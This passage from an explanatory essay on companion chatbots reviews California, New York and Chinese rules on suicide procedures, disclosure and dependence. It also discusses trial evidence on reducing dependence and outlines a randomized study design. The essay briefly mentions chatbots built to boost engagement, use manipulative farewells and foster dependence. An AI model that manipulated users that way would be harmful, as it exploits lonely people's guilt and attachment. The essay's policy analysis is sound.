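Laws can change the incentive by making some conduct expensive. US laws mostly set limits on harm. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

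New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The chatbot must also tell users, including adults, that it isn't human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Ruth talks for two hours a night, so she would never see the reminder that appears every three hours. Even if she saw it, it might not help much. Vecchione and colleagues' interviews and the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed both suggest that knowing a companion is artificial doesn't prevent guilt, obligation or grief.

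An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement, but legislators removed those restrictions before it passed. The final law gives a company no reason to choose the second chatbot in the table over the first, as long as the first handles crises properly and makes the required disclosures.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed something much closer to a relational standard. Its draft measures on human-like interactive AI would forbid providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, step in when someone showed signs of addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would also have to let users leave easily and stop when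 asked, which would rule out manipulative farewells.

The draft addresses the harm more directly than either American law, but two parts of it would be hard to apply well. A ban on design *goals* is easy to evade because a company can say it aimed only at user satisfaction, and it misses chatbots that foster dependence without anyone intending it. The duty to assess dependence requires the intimate monitoring that worries Nguyen and colleagues, and a state that can demand such assessments may want to use them for other purposes. A rule about conduct, such as requiring a chatbot to stop when the user says goodbye, avoids both problems because anyone can test compliance without knowing the company's intentions or monitoring users.

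### Has anything made users less dependent?

The British trial is still the best evidence that design matters. When the chatbot avoided a relationship, fewer people came to want the AI more while liking it less, so a developer can probably reduce one possible sign of dependence by changing how the chatbot talks. The researchers found no improvement in people's social lives, however. Their relationship-avoiding chatbot was simply colder and wasn't an attempt to meet either target. That coldness might suit Ruth, but it would be a poor way to care for Walter.

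Quitting chatbots altogether may reduce loneliness, as the deactivation study found, but that finding doesn't show how to build a better chatbot. For the other interventions described so far, from XiaoIce's 30-minute timeout to OpenAI's retraining, the reported figures measure what the system did but not whether its users became less dependent or saw more of their friends.

A company could test which target reduces the harm by randomly assigning willing users to the current chatbot, one trained on what they would endorse on reflection, or one trained to behave like a good friend, and following them for six months. It would ask how often they had seen other people, invite them to stop using the chatbot for a week, and record how many managed to. If 23% of users show signs of dependence with the current chatbot and a new version would reduce that to 19%, about the difference in the British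 trial, the company would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. It should recruit more to allow for dropouts. Chai and other companies already run live tests on far more people to find out which version of a chatbot keeps users coming back.
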